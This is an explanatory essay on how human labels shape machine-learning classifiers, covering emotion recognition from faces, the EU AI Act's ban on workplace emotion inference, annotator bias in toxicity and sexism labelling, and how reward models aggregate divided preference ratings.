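Barrett and colleagues, five researchers with differing views of emotion, reviewed the evidence on what faces reveal about emotion. They asked how often people make the expected expression when they feel an emotion (reliability), how rarely they make it otherwise (specificity), and whether the results generalise across situations and cultures.

Their main figures on reliability come from a meta-analysis by Durán and Fernández-Dols of 47 studies with 3,599 participants. The expected facial movements appeared in 19% of emotional episodes on average, ranging from 15% to 25% across individual emotions. The average correlation between the strength of the expression and a measure of the emotion was 0.32. These links are stronger than chance but weak. Angry people in these studies usually did not scowl. Barrett told the Association for Psychological Science,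 in *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, that people scowl about 25% of the time when angry. In an essay that Pocket republished as *Facial Expressions Do Not Reveal Emotions*, Barrett gives about 35%, which includes partial scowls.

Much less is known about specificity, because most studies did not report how often people made the expected face without feeling the emotion. But specificity matters a great deal for a product. Suppose an employee is angry for 100 of 2,000 working minutes and scowls for 25 of them. The employee also scowls for 95 (5%) of the other 1,900 minutes, mostly from concentration. A program that detects scowls perfectly and reports them as anger will be wrong for 95 of the 120 minutes it reports and miss 75 minutes of real anger.

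Smiles have similar problems. Researchers once treated the Duchenne smile, which wrinkles the corners of the eyes, as a sign of genuine happiness. But of 55 judo fighters filmed after winning a match, only eight smiled this way, and all eight were interacting with someone at the time.

Facial expressions and their interpretation also vary across cultures. When students in several countries posed emotions, their expressions of anger, fear and surprise were fairly similar, but those of sadness and disgust were less so. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea interpreted a wide-eyed, gasping face as a threat, whereas Westerners interpret it as fear. A 2026 review, *Data-driven psychophysical methods to diversify SIAs and address bias*, reports that people in East Asian cultures often recognise the standard faces for fear, surprise, anger and disgust less accurately than Westerners do. As of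 2019, Barrett and colleagues could not find a single study that had measured spontaneous facial movements during emotional episodes in a remote, small-scale society, which would be the most direct test of universality.

The review is strong evidence against reading a specific emotion from a specific expression, but its figures don't limit what a classifier could achieve, because they cover a few fixed patterns and a model can combine many small movements over time. The figures also depend on how experimenters decide that someone is angry, usually from the person's own report or from an event that ought to cause anger. If a mild insult in a laboratory fails to anger a participant, the missing scowl is wrongly counted as evidence against a link between anger and scowling. In a commentary criticizing the review, described by the Association for Psychological Science, Tracy and others argued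 that expressions are meaningful even without a one-to-one match to six emotions, and proposed measuring the voice, head and body as well.

### Expressions and contexts in six million videos

For *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (2020), Cowen and Keltner's team trained one neural network to label facial expressions and others to label the context of a video, such as a wedding or a practical joke. They ran these networks on six million public videos from 144 countries and checked which expressions occurred in which contexts. "Awe" was more common in videos with fireworks, for example, and "triumph" at sporting events. In *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe* (2021), Cowen and Prasad report that 70% of the associations found in each of twelve world regions were shared across regions.

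Critics call the argument circular because the expression network learned its labels from people. According to Scientific American's *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game*, English-speaking raters in India provided 273,599 ratings of 186,744 short clips. Barrett pointed out that these raters all came from one culture and region and chose from emotion words such as "anger" instead of descriptions such as "scowl".

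The team ruled out one kind of circularity. A network given the whole video might classify it as a wedding partly because people are smiling, which would build a link between expressions and contexts into the data. The researchers therefore identified the context of half of the videos from the title and description alone. The associations between expressions and contexts were similar, though slightly weaker, with this method.

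A second possible problem is that the raters saw the scene around each face. Suppose they called an open-mouthed shout "triumph" because it often appeared in stadiums. The network received only the face but would learn to give that shout the same name, so the finding that "triumph" occurs at sporting events would be partly a product of the labelling. But the comparison between regions does not depend on the name. If the label were "pattern 7" and pattern 7 appeared at sporting events in both Brazil and Japan, people in the two countries would still be making similar faces in similar situations.

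The limited list of labels is a harder problem to solve. If people in one region celebrate with an expression that the Indian raters did not recognise as distinct, the network has no label for it, and the difference will not appear in the results. The regions could therefore seem more similar than they are. The network might also respond to things that often appear in a context, such as a helmet or sunglasses, although the researchers tested it for consistency across demographic groups and kept only the 16 expressions on which it performed best.

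Cowen and several co-authors later acknowledged some of these limits in *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* (Brooks, Kim et al., 2024), writing that earlier networks had learned from a single culture's ratings and captured less than half of the variation in expression even within that culture. For this study, 5,833 people in China, Ethiopia, India, South Africa, the United States and Venezuela imitated faces from 4,659 pictures and rated, in their own language, what each expression meant. Because a random mix of people imitated each face, a network trained on the imitations could not rely on the original person's age, gender or surroundings. The network also learned each country's ratings separately, without being told which words were translations of each other. The researchers found 28 dimensions of meaning, with strong evidence that 21 were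 universal.

This answers much of Barrett's objection about the raters, supports the claim that people in many modern countries interpret faces similarly, and makes perceived emotion a more defensible target for a classifier. But neither study measured what the people in the original pictures and videos felt. Brooks and colleagues say this was not their purpose, and Cowen told Scientific American that "we don't know what somebody's feeling based on their facial muscle movements". The two bodies of evidence are therefore compatible. A smile may have a similar meaning to observers in Caracas and Beijing, and occur at weddings in both cities, but still be a poor guide to whether a particular guest is happy.

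### Labels from people's own reports

A developer who wants to detect feelings could train on people's own reports instead of observers' labels. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* describes such an experiment, which used 45,231 videos of people's reactions in North America, Europe and Japan. The researchers found at least twelve dimensions of facial expression that distinguished the emotions people reported, despite very large differences between individuals. Faces therefore carry more information about feelings than the six standard expressions do. *Beyond Valence and Arousal* raises the possibility that sensitive cameras could detect emotional patterns too subtle for human observers. If so, observers' labels would be the wrong training data because they would omit these patterns.

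Self-reports have their own problems. Some people struggle to put feelings into words, and others may not notice a feeling. An employee who knows their employer will read the answer has a reason not to report anger.

### Multimodal models across cultures

Vision-language models can label both gender and emotion without special training, but recent tests suggest that they label emotion best for Western cultures. *ArtECulture* (2026) asked such models to predict the emotions that images convey in English, Chinese and Arabic cultural settings. Accuracy was highest for the English setting whatever the language of the prompt, so translation alone does not explain the gap. Giving the models a collection of cultural knowledge helped a lot for Chinese, moderately for Arabic and hardly at all for English, which suggests that they already had such knowledge for English but lacked it for the other two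 cultures.

*Tears or Cheers?* (2026) tested models in seven languages on situations that evoke different emotions in different cultures. Models did worse with pictures than with text alone, and worse in Chinese, Japanese and Swahili than in English and Spanish, although models built for many languages were more consistent. Neither benchmark focuses on faces, so they do not measure how well these models read expressions. They show, however, that the emotional reactions a model treats as normal can be culturally specific, which matters if the model uses the situation to interpret a face. Barrett and colleagues recommend adding context, but a model that has learned only one culture's customs may misinterpret the context too.

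### The European ban on inferring emotions

Article 5(1)(f) of the European Union's AI Act bans selling or using AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that the ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as the face, voice or gestures, so it does not cover analysing the mood of an employee's emails.

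The law's recitals, which explain its purpose, give two kinds of reason. The first is scientific, and Recital 44 cites limited reliability, a lack of specificity and limited generalisability, the same three weaknesses that Barrett and colleagues had examined. It also warns of discriminatory results. For example, Nazanin Andalibi, an information scientist at the University of Michigan, told Scientific American that some algorithms associate Black faces with negative emotions however much the person smiles. The second reason is the imbalance of power, since workers and students can rarely refuse.

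The scientific objections apply equally to a shop that analyses its customers' emotions, which the ban allows. Only the imbalance of power explains why the law singles out work and education. Because greater accuracy wouldn't remove that imbalance, a more accurate classifier would still be illegal there. The ban therefore reflects a judgement about legitimacy as well as validity.

The European Commission's guidelines interpret the ban broadly in some respects. They count recruitment as part of the workplace and admissions as part of education. The medical exception covers therapeutic devices but not general monitoring for stress or burnout, and the safety exception covers threats to life and health but not theft or fraud. Pain and fatigue do not count as emotions, so a system may monitor a pilot for tiredness. Detecting an expression is also not emotion recognition by itself. According to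 Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses*, software may identify a smile, but concluding that the person is happy is emotion recognition. Barrett and colleagues draw nearly the same distinction between facial movements and emotions. The ban may be easy to evade in practice, because a manager who receives a daily count of an employee's smiles can use it to infer how the employee feels.

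Other uses remain legal, and CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II* gives the example of call centres that track customers' emotions by voice. The Act classifies such systems as high-risk, which brings additional obligations. It is less clear whether the ban covers inferring intentions, such as a plan to resign. The Act's definition of emotion recognition mentions intentions but the ban does not, and the Dutch data protection authority reads the ban as covering both emotions and intentions.

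The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and the Commission approved its non-binding guidelines two days later (Marassi, 2025, *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*). The Act's penalty rules took effect on 2 August 2025. They allow fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and leave most enforcement to national authorities. Regulators had already used data protection law against emotion recognition. In 2022 the Hungarian authority fined Budapest Bank, which had used AI to analyse the emotions of customers and employees in recorded calls, and ordered it to stop analysing emotions.

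### Biometric categorisation and gender

The next paragraph of the Act, Article 5(1)(g), bans systems that use biometric data to sort individual people by race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. A company in the EU may therefore not use a face classifier to deduce that a customer is gay. The list does not include gender, so this paragraph would not stop the company from running a gender check like the one at Giggle for Girls. Other rules might, including discrimination and data protection law, and the Act treats some categorisation by protected characteristics as high-risk.

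The ban on categorisation also exempts the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, so researchers can still add racial labels to a collection of faces to test whether a product works equally well for everyone. The exemption requires the pictures to have been acquired lawfully, but it doesn't require the labels to be accurate or the people shown to agree with them.

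## Labels for toxic and offensive language

Observers' labels are weak evidence of what a stranger feels, but they seem better suited to identifying offensive language. No document or self-report could show that a comment is offensive independently of how people react to it. If being offensive means provoking those reactions, a classifier trained on them is trained to predict the right thing. The dispute is then about whose reactions it learned and what the annotators knew about the speaker.

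The best-known classifier of toxic language is Perspective API, from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. A website sends it a comment and gets back a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw's researchers define a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion.

### African American English and the label "offensive"

In 2019, Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%. In African American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans, the two sentences mean the same thing, and neither is rude. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, traced such results to the labels annotators gave to tweets.

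"The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection" (Sap et al., 2019) examined two collections of tweets often used to train hate speech classifiers. One has about 25,000 tweets labelled "hate speech", "offensive" or "none", and the other has about 100,000 labelled "hateful", "abusive", "spam" or "none". Neither records the tweeters' race, so the researchers estimated each tweet's dialect from its words. The estimated probability that a tweet was in African American English correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection and at 0.35 with "abusive" in the larger one.

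These correlations do not prove that the annotators were wrong. The smaller collection consists of tweets found by searching for terms from a database of hate speech, so its African American English tweets are not typical of the dialect.

Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each collection and counted its errors on held-out tweets.

| Error | African American English (%) | White-aligned English (%) |
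|---|---|---|
| Smaller collection: wrongly "offensive" | 46.3 | 9.0 |
| Smaller collection: wrongly "none" | 1.1 | 7.9 |
| Larger collection: wrongly "abusive" | 26.0 | 4.5 |
| Larger collection: wrongly "none" | 4.2 | 30.5 |

Each percentage is a share of the tweets to which the label did not apply, so the first classifier flagged almost half of the African American English tweets that annotators had considered inoffensive. This problem is not visible in its overall accuracy, which was 94.3% for African American English and 87.5% for White-aligned English. The classifier could have such a high error rate on inoffensive African American English tweets and still be 94.3% accurate only if annotators had labelled at least 87% of the African American English tweets "offensive", leaving few inoffensive ones to misclassify. The table also treats the annotators' labels as correct, so if they wrongly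 called a harmless tweet offensive and the classifier agreed, the tweet counts as a success.

The same pattern appeared in tweets from other sources. Among users who had stated their race in a survey, the first classifier gave tweets by Black users an average 20.0% probability of being offensive, compared with 13.5% for tweets by white users. Nobody had labelled these tweets, so the comparison assumes, as the researchers acknowledge, that the two groups' tweets are equally offensive on average.

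An experiment with annotators provides the best evidence that the labels were part of the problem. Crowdworkers judged 1,351 tweets under three conditions, with five workers per tweet in each. Some saw only the tweet, some also saw its estimated dialect, and some were asked to consider the author's likely race. Workers who saw only the tweet judged that African American English tweets could offend someone 42.5% of the time. This fell to 33.1% with the dialect and 30.1% with the prompt about race. Workers found the tweets personally offensive 26.9% of the time when they saw only the tweet and 18.0% with the prompt about race, but the drop with the dialect was not statistically significant.

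The tweets were the same in every condition, so the information must have changed the labels. It may have helped workers understand the tweets, or made them anxious not to seem prejudiced. Three quarters of the workers were white, and speakers of the dialect were not asked to decide which labels were right. But the experiment shows that annotators who see only text may lack information they need to judge it, and a classifier that receives only text lacks the same information.

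### Beliefs, group membership and country

Annotators with the same information still disagree, and their beliefs predict part of the disagreement. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts for offensiveness and racism. Five posts were anti-Black, five were in African American English, and five contained swearing not aimed at any group. The participants also filled in questionnaires on seven attitudes, including racist beliefs, which were measured by denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities.

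Annotators with more racist beliefs rated the anti-Black posts as less offensive (a correlation of −0.51) and less racist (−0.57). These beliefs account for about a third of the variation between annotators in the racism ratings. Race mattered much less, with Black annotators giving these posts an average of 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness and white annotators 3.59. Black and white annotators did not differ significantly in their ratings of the posts in African American English, which the researchers had not expected. Annotators with more traditional values found swearing somewhat more offensive (a correlation of 0.25).

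Fifteen handpicked posts are an unusual test, so the researchers also had 173 people rate 571 posts from existing datasets, with six people rating each post. Annotators with more racist beliefs again gave anti-Black posts lower ratings, and conservative annotators rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist than liberal annotators did. Some other associations were only borderline.

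Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, recruited annotators by identity instead of measuring their beliefs. They formed three pools of Americans aged 18 to 35: African American people, LGBTQ people, and a control pool of people who were neither. Five people from each pool labelled each of 25,500 comments on news articles. The researchers chose two thirds of these comments for mentioning Black or LGBTQ people.

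On average, the pools hardly differed. The control pool's odds of giving a more toxic rating were 0.957 times those of the LGBTQ pool. At that ratio, if the LGBTQ pool called 20% of comments toxic, the control pool would call 19.3% toxic. The difference between the control and African American pools was smaller and not statistically significant. The largest gap was for threats, where the control pool's odds were 0.71 times those of the African American pool.

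The averages conceal differences in both directions. The control pool's mean rating differed from the African American pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale for about 12% of the comments, and from the LGBTQ pool's for almost the same share. In one comment, the writer remarked that a news story didn't mention that a killer was black and the victims white. All five African American annotators labelled the comment toxic, and none of the control annotators did. Four of the five control annotators labelled "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" toxic, but none of the LGBTQ annotators did.

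Some of that 12% must be due to chance. If each rater were equally likely to call a comment "toxic" (−1) or "not toxic" (1), the average ratings of two panels of five from the same population would differ by at least one point about 11% of the time. Raters agree more than this on most comments, so chance probably explains only part of the 12%. Goyal and colleagues did not compare two panels from the same pool, which would have shown how much. Their stronger evidence is that 71% of the comments with large differences mentioned identity, compared with about half of those with no difference.

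Offensiveness ratings also differ between countries, but far less than between individuals. *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset in which 4,309 people in 21 countries rated 4,554 English-language comments from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". At least three people from each of eight world regions rated each comment. An earlier analysis of these ratings, *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023), reports that the average was highest in the Arab countries (1.19) and lowest in Oceania and the group of countries around China (both 0.80). Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly. Yet region explained only 0.7% of the variation in ratings and country 2.9%, while differences between individuals explained 39.5%.

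Part of that 39.5% may come from how people use a rating scale, because some people choose high numbers for everything. Moral values explain some of the rest. The participants answered a questionnaire about six moral concerns, such as care for others and respect for authority. A person who scored one point above their country's average on care rated comments 0.14 points more offensive.

Agreement was low even within a region, between 0.09 and 0.14, where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers had chosen many of the comments because they divided earlier annotators, so agreement on ordinary comments would be higher. The participants also had to read English fluently, which makes them unrepresentative of people in countries such as Brazil or Egypt.

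A company that recruits raters in a single region could get quite different training labels. When three people's ratings decided each region's label, a comment about transgender athletes was labeled offensive in four regions and not offensive in four others. Three different raters might have reversed the label in some regions. Labels differed most between regions for comments about social groups.

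### What the classifiers learned

Goyal and colleagues trained three copies of BERT, a pre-trained language model, each on the labels from one pool. They used existing test sets to compare the copies with Perspective by AUC, which here is the chance that a toxic comment gets a higher score than a harmless one.

| Model | Artificial sentences | HateCheck | Civil Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.994 | 0.664 | 0.974 |
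| Trained on the control pool | 0.973 | 0.746 | 0.903 |
| Trained on the African American pool | 0.972 | 0.709 | 0.914 |
| Trained on the LGBTQ pool | 0.987 | 0.792 | 0.869 |

The researchers emphasise that the model trained on the LGBTQ pool's labels beat Perspective on HateCheck, a collection of test sentences about hate speech, although Perspective had far more training data. But the African American pool's model did worse than the control pool's on HateCheck, and the LGBTQ pool's model did worst on Civil Comments. Recruiting annotators from an affected group therefore does not reliably raise test scores. The scores are also weak evidence of which model serves that group better, because other annotators labelled the test data.

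The effect is clearer in individual comments. One writer supported the LGBT cause and objected to the idea that gay marriage is a sin. The control pool's model scored this comment 0.52 for toxicity, while the LGBTQ pool's model scored it 0.12. A website using the control pool's model with a cut-off of 0.5 would have flagged the comment.

Two of the studies also examined whose judgements Perspective resembles. For anti-Black posts, its scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of annotators who scored high on racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of the other annotators. *Annotators with Attitudes* interprets this as a sign that Perspective underestimates anti-Black toxicity. The evidence is weak, because the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056) and a correlation shows whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, not whether one set is too low. For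 posts in African American English, Perspective agreed significantly more with people who believe there is one correct way to use English. The researchers call this part of their work a pilot study. Davani and colleagues compared Perspective with the majority verdicts of their eight regions and report that it matches some regions and moral outlooks better than others.

### Sexism in three Arabic dialects

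These studies mostly compare groups of annotators. In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) show how keeping every annotator's vote affects a classifier's errors. They collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic from videos on subjects such as marriage, work and dress. Three native speakers of each dialect decided whether each comment was sexist towards women. The annotators had a written definition and examples of eight types of sexism and five types of non-sexist comment that mention women.

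| Annotators who answered "sexist" | Share of comments (%) | Majority label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6 | Not sexist |
| One | 16.1 | Not sexist |
| Two | 18.1 | Sexist |
| Three | 24.3 | Sexist |

The annotators disagreed on about a third of the comments, and more than two in five of the comments that a majority labeled "sexist" got that label by a single vote.

The researchers trained two Arabic language models, MARBERT and AraBERT, on the majority labels for four-fifths of the comments and kept the rest for testing. They also gave the annotators' definition of sexism and a few labelled examples to GPT-5.6 Terra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, and to four models built for Arabic. On a measure that weights both labels equally, where 1 is perfect, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.80 and AraBERT 0.77. The other four prompted models scored lower, mainly because most of them labelled far too many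 comments as sexist.

GPT-5.6 Terra and the two trained models were wrong on 30% to 45% of the divided comments and 9% to 23% of the unanimous ones. On a divided comment, one of the three annotators disagrees with the majority, so an annotator picked at random would also be "wrong" a third of the time. Errors on unanimous comments are stronger evidence of a model's failure, because no annotator chose the model's label.

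GPT-5.6 Terra and the trained models had similar overall scores but made opposite kinds of mistakes. False alarms made up 71% to 86% of GPT-5.6 Terra's errors. It flagged more than half of the comments that only one annotator considered sexist, and about a fifth of those that no annotator did. The trained models more often missed sexism. They missed 12% to 26% of the comments that all three annotators had labelled sexist.

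Bazaid and Zubiaga sorted 245 of the errors by content. Of the 89 comments that only GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly flagged as sexist, 35 gave religious or modesty advice, such as telling a woman that the hijab is an obligation and not a choice. Another 22 were neutral discussions of gender roles, money or law. The two trained models together missed 73 sexist comments that GPT-5.6 Terra caught. Of these, 21 contained a generalisation about women within a longer story, and 20 prescribed or idealised roles for women, for example by calling obedience a wife's duty. Only one person did the sorting, and it covered only errors, so it does not show how often the models classified such comments correctly.

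Although the gap between these models is only 0.03, the choice matters a lot to users, because one would remove religious discussion that local annotators found acceptable and the other would leave up demands that wives obey. It is less clear which model is closer to the truth about the hijab comment. GPT-5.6 Terra had the annotators' definition, which covers discrimination against women and stereotypes about them, and someone could sincerely apply it to a dress rule for women alone. But the annotators mostly read such comments as religious advice. Bazaid and Zubiaga say that their data cannot show whether the model is biased against religious content or interprets gender norms differently.

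The nine annotators, all aged 20 to 31, were too few and too close in age to represent their societies. In each dialect, two men could outvote one woman on whether a comment was sexist towards women. All the prompted models did worst on Egyptian comments, whose annotators applied the label least often. Because each dialect had its own annotators, the study cannot separate any weakness of the models in Egyptian Arabic from a difference in the annotators' standards.

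### Mistakes, ambiguous comments and different standards

Annotators may disagree because one of them made a mistake, because the comment is ambiguous, or because they interpret it the same way but apply different standards. Each cause requires a different remedy and leaves different evidence.

| Cause | If the same person judges again | If annotators get more context | If the panel grows |
|---|---|---|---|
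| Mistake | The label often changes | Little effect | The majority becomes reliable |
| Ambiguous comment | The label may change | Disagreement shrinks | The split persists |
| Different standards | The label stays the same | Disagreement persists | The result depends on who joins |

To detect mistakes, researchers include comments with obvious answers and repeat some earlier ones. Bazaid and Zubiaga's annotators were right on 95% to 100% of 450 obvious comments, and they repeated their earlier label 93.4% of the time. If every change of label came from a random mistake, each annotator would mislabel about 3.4% of comments. Three annotators who otherwise always agreed would then disagree on about 10% of comments, but the actual figure was 34%. Mistakes therefore explain less than a third of the disagreement, assuming that annotators make them independently and don't repeat labels from memory.

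The natural way to test for ambiguity is to add context. Telling workers about a tweet's dialect changed many labels, which suggests that some workers had misread the tweets. Of 14 sexist Arabic comments that both trained models and both versions of the GPT-5.6 Terra prompt missed, six were sexist only in light of the video or the earlier discussion. *Conflicts in Texts* (Liu and Roth, 2025), a survey of conflicting information in language data, cites earlier work that listed missing context, ambiguity and error as separate causes of disagreement over offensive language.

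Annotators with different standards differ consistently in how often they apply a label. One Moroccan annotator labelled about a third of the comments sexist and another labelled more than half, although both did well on the obvious cases. The second annotator probably had a lower threshold for calling something sexist, since carelessness or confusing comments would be unlikely to produce such a gap. The link between racist beliefs and ratings of anti-Black posts is another sign of differing standards, since few people could misunderstand "I don't like black doctors".

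Wan, Kim and Kang (2023), in *Everyone's Voice Matters*, propose a way to separate disagreement due to the text from disagreement due to the choice of annotators. They train a model to predict how much annotators will disagree, given the text and the annotators' age, gender, ethnicity and similar details. Then they rerun the prediction on the same text with invented annotators, using 28 combinations of gender and ethnicity. They attribute the disagreement to the text if the prediction changes little, and to the choice of annotators if it changes a lot. The method may miss differences in standards that cut across demographic groups. If half the people in every group think blasphemy is offensive, changing the group would not change the prediction, and the method would attribute the disagreement to the text.

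The pattern of disagreement is another clue to its cause. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) treats the spread of ratings and the opposition between stances as separate prediction targets. On a five-point scale, ratings of 2, 3, 3 and 4 suggest hesitation, while ratings of 1, 1, 5 and 5 suggest two camps. But the causes overlap in practice, because an ambiguous comment gives each annotator's standards more room to affect the label.

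### Labelling by written policy

A platform may need annotators to judge only whether a comment breaks its policy, not whether they find it offensive. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) introduced the distinction between this approach, called prescriptive annotation, and descriptive annotation, which invites annotators to give their own views.

Explicit guidelines can make labels very consistent. Annotators followed such guidelines for *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), a set of test sentences for hate speech classifiers, and disagreement was below 5% in most languages. Language experts reviewed the disagreements and attributed the vast majority to failures to apply the guidelines. This suggests that when the rule is clear, a deviating label is usually a mistake that majority voting can correct.

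However, the test's creators wrote its sentences to fit its categories, and real comments fit categories less neatly. The Arabic annotators disagreed on a third of the comments despite having detailed guidelines. In the 21-country study, half of the participants received a one-sentence definition of extremely offensive language, which reduced the differences between regions but left them significant. Annotators have to interpret a rule that mentions stereotypes or insults, and they use their own standards to do so.

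If a platform's annotators agree perfectly on which comments break its policy, a classifier trained on their labels can represent that attribute well. But the policy may still define offensiveness incorrectly. For example, a rule that every use of a certain slur is offensive would be easy to apply, but annotators following it would label a comment offensive even when a Black speaker used a reclaimed slur as a friendly greeting. Their labels would then reproduce the bias that Sap and colleagues found in 2019, despite the perfect agreement.

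In a more contested example, the Arabic guidelines count it as sexist to say that a woman is a jewel whom a man must guard and protect, because such praise treats women as dependent. Many people would consider the remark a compliment. Annotators trained to apply the guideline would agree on the label, but their agreement would not persuade anyone who rejects the guideline. Definitions of hate speech also differ among researchers, laws and platforms, so two annotators who faithfully follow different definitions could give the same comment opposite labels.

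Annotators seldom choose the labeling rule. Smart and colleagues point out that annotators rarely have any way to challenge the labels they must apply, and that the company paying for the work is assumed to have the authority to decide what the labels mean. Polling annotators would not settle which rule to use. Davani and colleagues warn that a group's tendency to find more content offensive does not by itself mean that moderation should differ for that group, and they refuse to treat any culture's labels as more correct.

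A written policy still has advantages over a poll of annotators. Users can read it before they post, moderators can tell them which rule they broke, and critics can object to a particular sentence. A private forum may also ban swearing without claiming that swearing is wrong everywhere. These arguments for a written policy are strongest when the platform describes its classifier's output as a likely breach of its rules. They are weaker for a very large platform whose users have no comparable alternative, since its rules determine what many people can say in public.

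### Perspective API in 2026

Perspective follows the descriptive approach more than the prescriptive one. Its annotators receive a definition, but they must judge for themselves whether a comment is "unreasonable" or "likely to make people leave". Goyal and colleagues treat its score as comparable to the fraction of annotators who call a comment toxic. A website that deletes every comment scoring above 0.8 treats the score as a measure of how bad a comment is, but a mild insult that everybody recognises can score higher than a veiled threat that only its targets understand.

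Jigsaw has announced that it will end the service after 2026, and nobody will then be able to repeat the published tests of its bias. Websites that relied on it can train their own classifier or write a prompt for a general-purpose language model. The Arabic results suggest that they should compare the two options on comments from their own users and keep the individual votes, because the two may make opposite errors even when their overall scores are similar.

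## Safety and preference labels for chatbots

The general-purpose language models that websites could use in place of Perspective have also learned from human labels. A company usually starts with a model trained to continue text and has annotators choose the better of two answers to the same request. It then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices by giving every answer a score, and adjusts the chatbot so that its answers get high scores. Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback.

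The instructions typically ask annotators which answer is more helpful, more harmless or safer, and all three attributes are contested. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) includes an example in which a user asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One answer rejects physical discipline, and the other lists some methods. Two annotators who understand both answers can still disagree about which is more helpful, because they disagree about the treatment of animals or about how far a chatbot should question a request.

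### One score for a divided population

If two answers have the scores r₁ and r₂, the reward model's predicted probability that an annotator prefers answer 1 is

P(1 over 2) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))).

The predicted probability that an annotator prefers answer 1 is 0.5 if the two answers have equal scores, and 0.73 if answer 1 scores one point higher. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, so with only two answers the prediction would converge on the share of annotators who prefer answer 1. With three or more answers, one score per answer usually can't match the shares for every pair at once.

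Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what happens instead. They assume unlimited data, a model that can give any score, and annotators who compare all pairs equally often. At the lowest loss, every answer a then satisfies

Σ_b P(a over b) = Σ_b p(a, b),

where the sums run over the other answers and p(a, b) is the actual share of annotators who prefer a to b. Each answer's predicted wins therefore add up to its actual wins. A higher score means more predicted wins, so the scores put the answers in order of how often they win on average. This is the order given by the Borda count, a voting rule in which a candidate gets one point from each voter for every rival the voter ranks lower.

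Suppose a user writes that a close friend has died. Answer X offers religious comfort, Y offers secular sympathy, and Z lists practical steps. Fifty-five percent of the annotators rank the answers X, Y, Z, and the other 45% rank them Y, Z, X.

| Comparison | Annotators who prefer the first (%) | Reward model's prediction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| X or Y | 55 | 37 |
| X or Z | 55 | 73 |
| Y or Z | 100 | 82 |

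On average, X wins 55% of its comparisons, Y wins 72.5% and Z wins 22.5%. Y therefore gets the highest score, although 55% of annotators prefer X to Y. With X's score set to 0, Y's is 0.53 and Z's is −0.99, so the reward model predicts that 63% of annotators prefer Y to X. A chatbot trained on these scores will learn to give everyone Y.

That may be a good result. Y is everyone's first or second choice, while 45% of annotators put X last, so a chatbot that can give only one answer arguably should give Y. But the result depends on details that have little to do with the merits of X and Y. Without Z in the comparisons, X would beat Y by 55 to 45, even though nobody prefers Z to Y. X would also get the highest score if annotators saw X and Y together more than 4.5 times as often as each of the other pairs. Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out a known weakness of the Borda count, which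 is that annotators can gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 55% who favour X pretended to prefer Z to Y, X would come first, with average wins of 55%, against 50% for Z and 45% for Y.

Comparisons also leave out how much people care. In another of the paper's examples, a company trains a chatbot to help school students apply to college, using feedback from its mostly well-off customers. Most of these customers would rather read about something other than Pell Grants, a form of federal aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. This slightly improves the service for the majority and may cost a poorer student the chance to go to college. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit of each answer from comparisons alone. They also prove that comparisons still rank the answers correctly by average benefit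 when people's departures from the average follow the same pattern for every answer. Giving strong feelings less weight does, however, stop a small group with extreme preferences from dominating.

The labels may also combine answers to different questions. In a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, some annotators chose the more helpful and honest of two answers, and others chose the more harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part and on both together, then tested them on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

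| Labels used for training | Harmful answer scored above the safe one (%) | Agreement with annotators on helpfulness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4 | 72.6 |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7 | 49.5 |
| Both | 25.1 | 68.2 |

The combined model has no information about which question an annotator was answering. A detailed reply to a dangerous request rates well on one criterion but badly on the other, and in a quarter of these cases the combined score was higher for the harmful reply. Adding annotators would not have fixed this, because the instructions themselves conflicted.

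### Safety ratings from varied groups

Developers also ask people to judge whether a chatbot's answers are safe, usually with three to five raters per conversation. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) used far more raters in *DICES Dataset* to see how ratings differ between groups. In the conversations they used, people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. For the smaller of two collections, DICES-350, they recruited 123 people in the United States of varied age, gender and ethnicity, and removed 19 for careless work. Each of the remaining 104 rated all 350 conversations on 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy.

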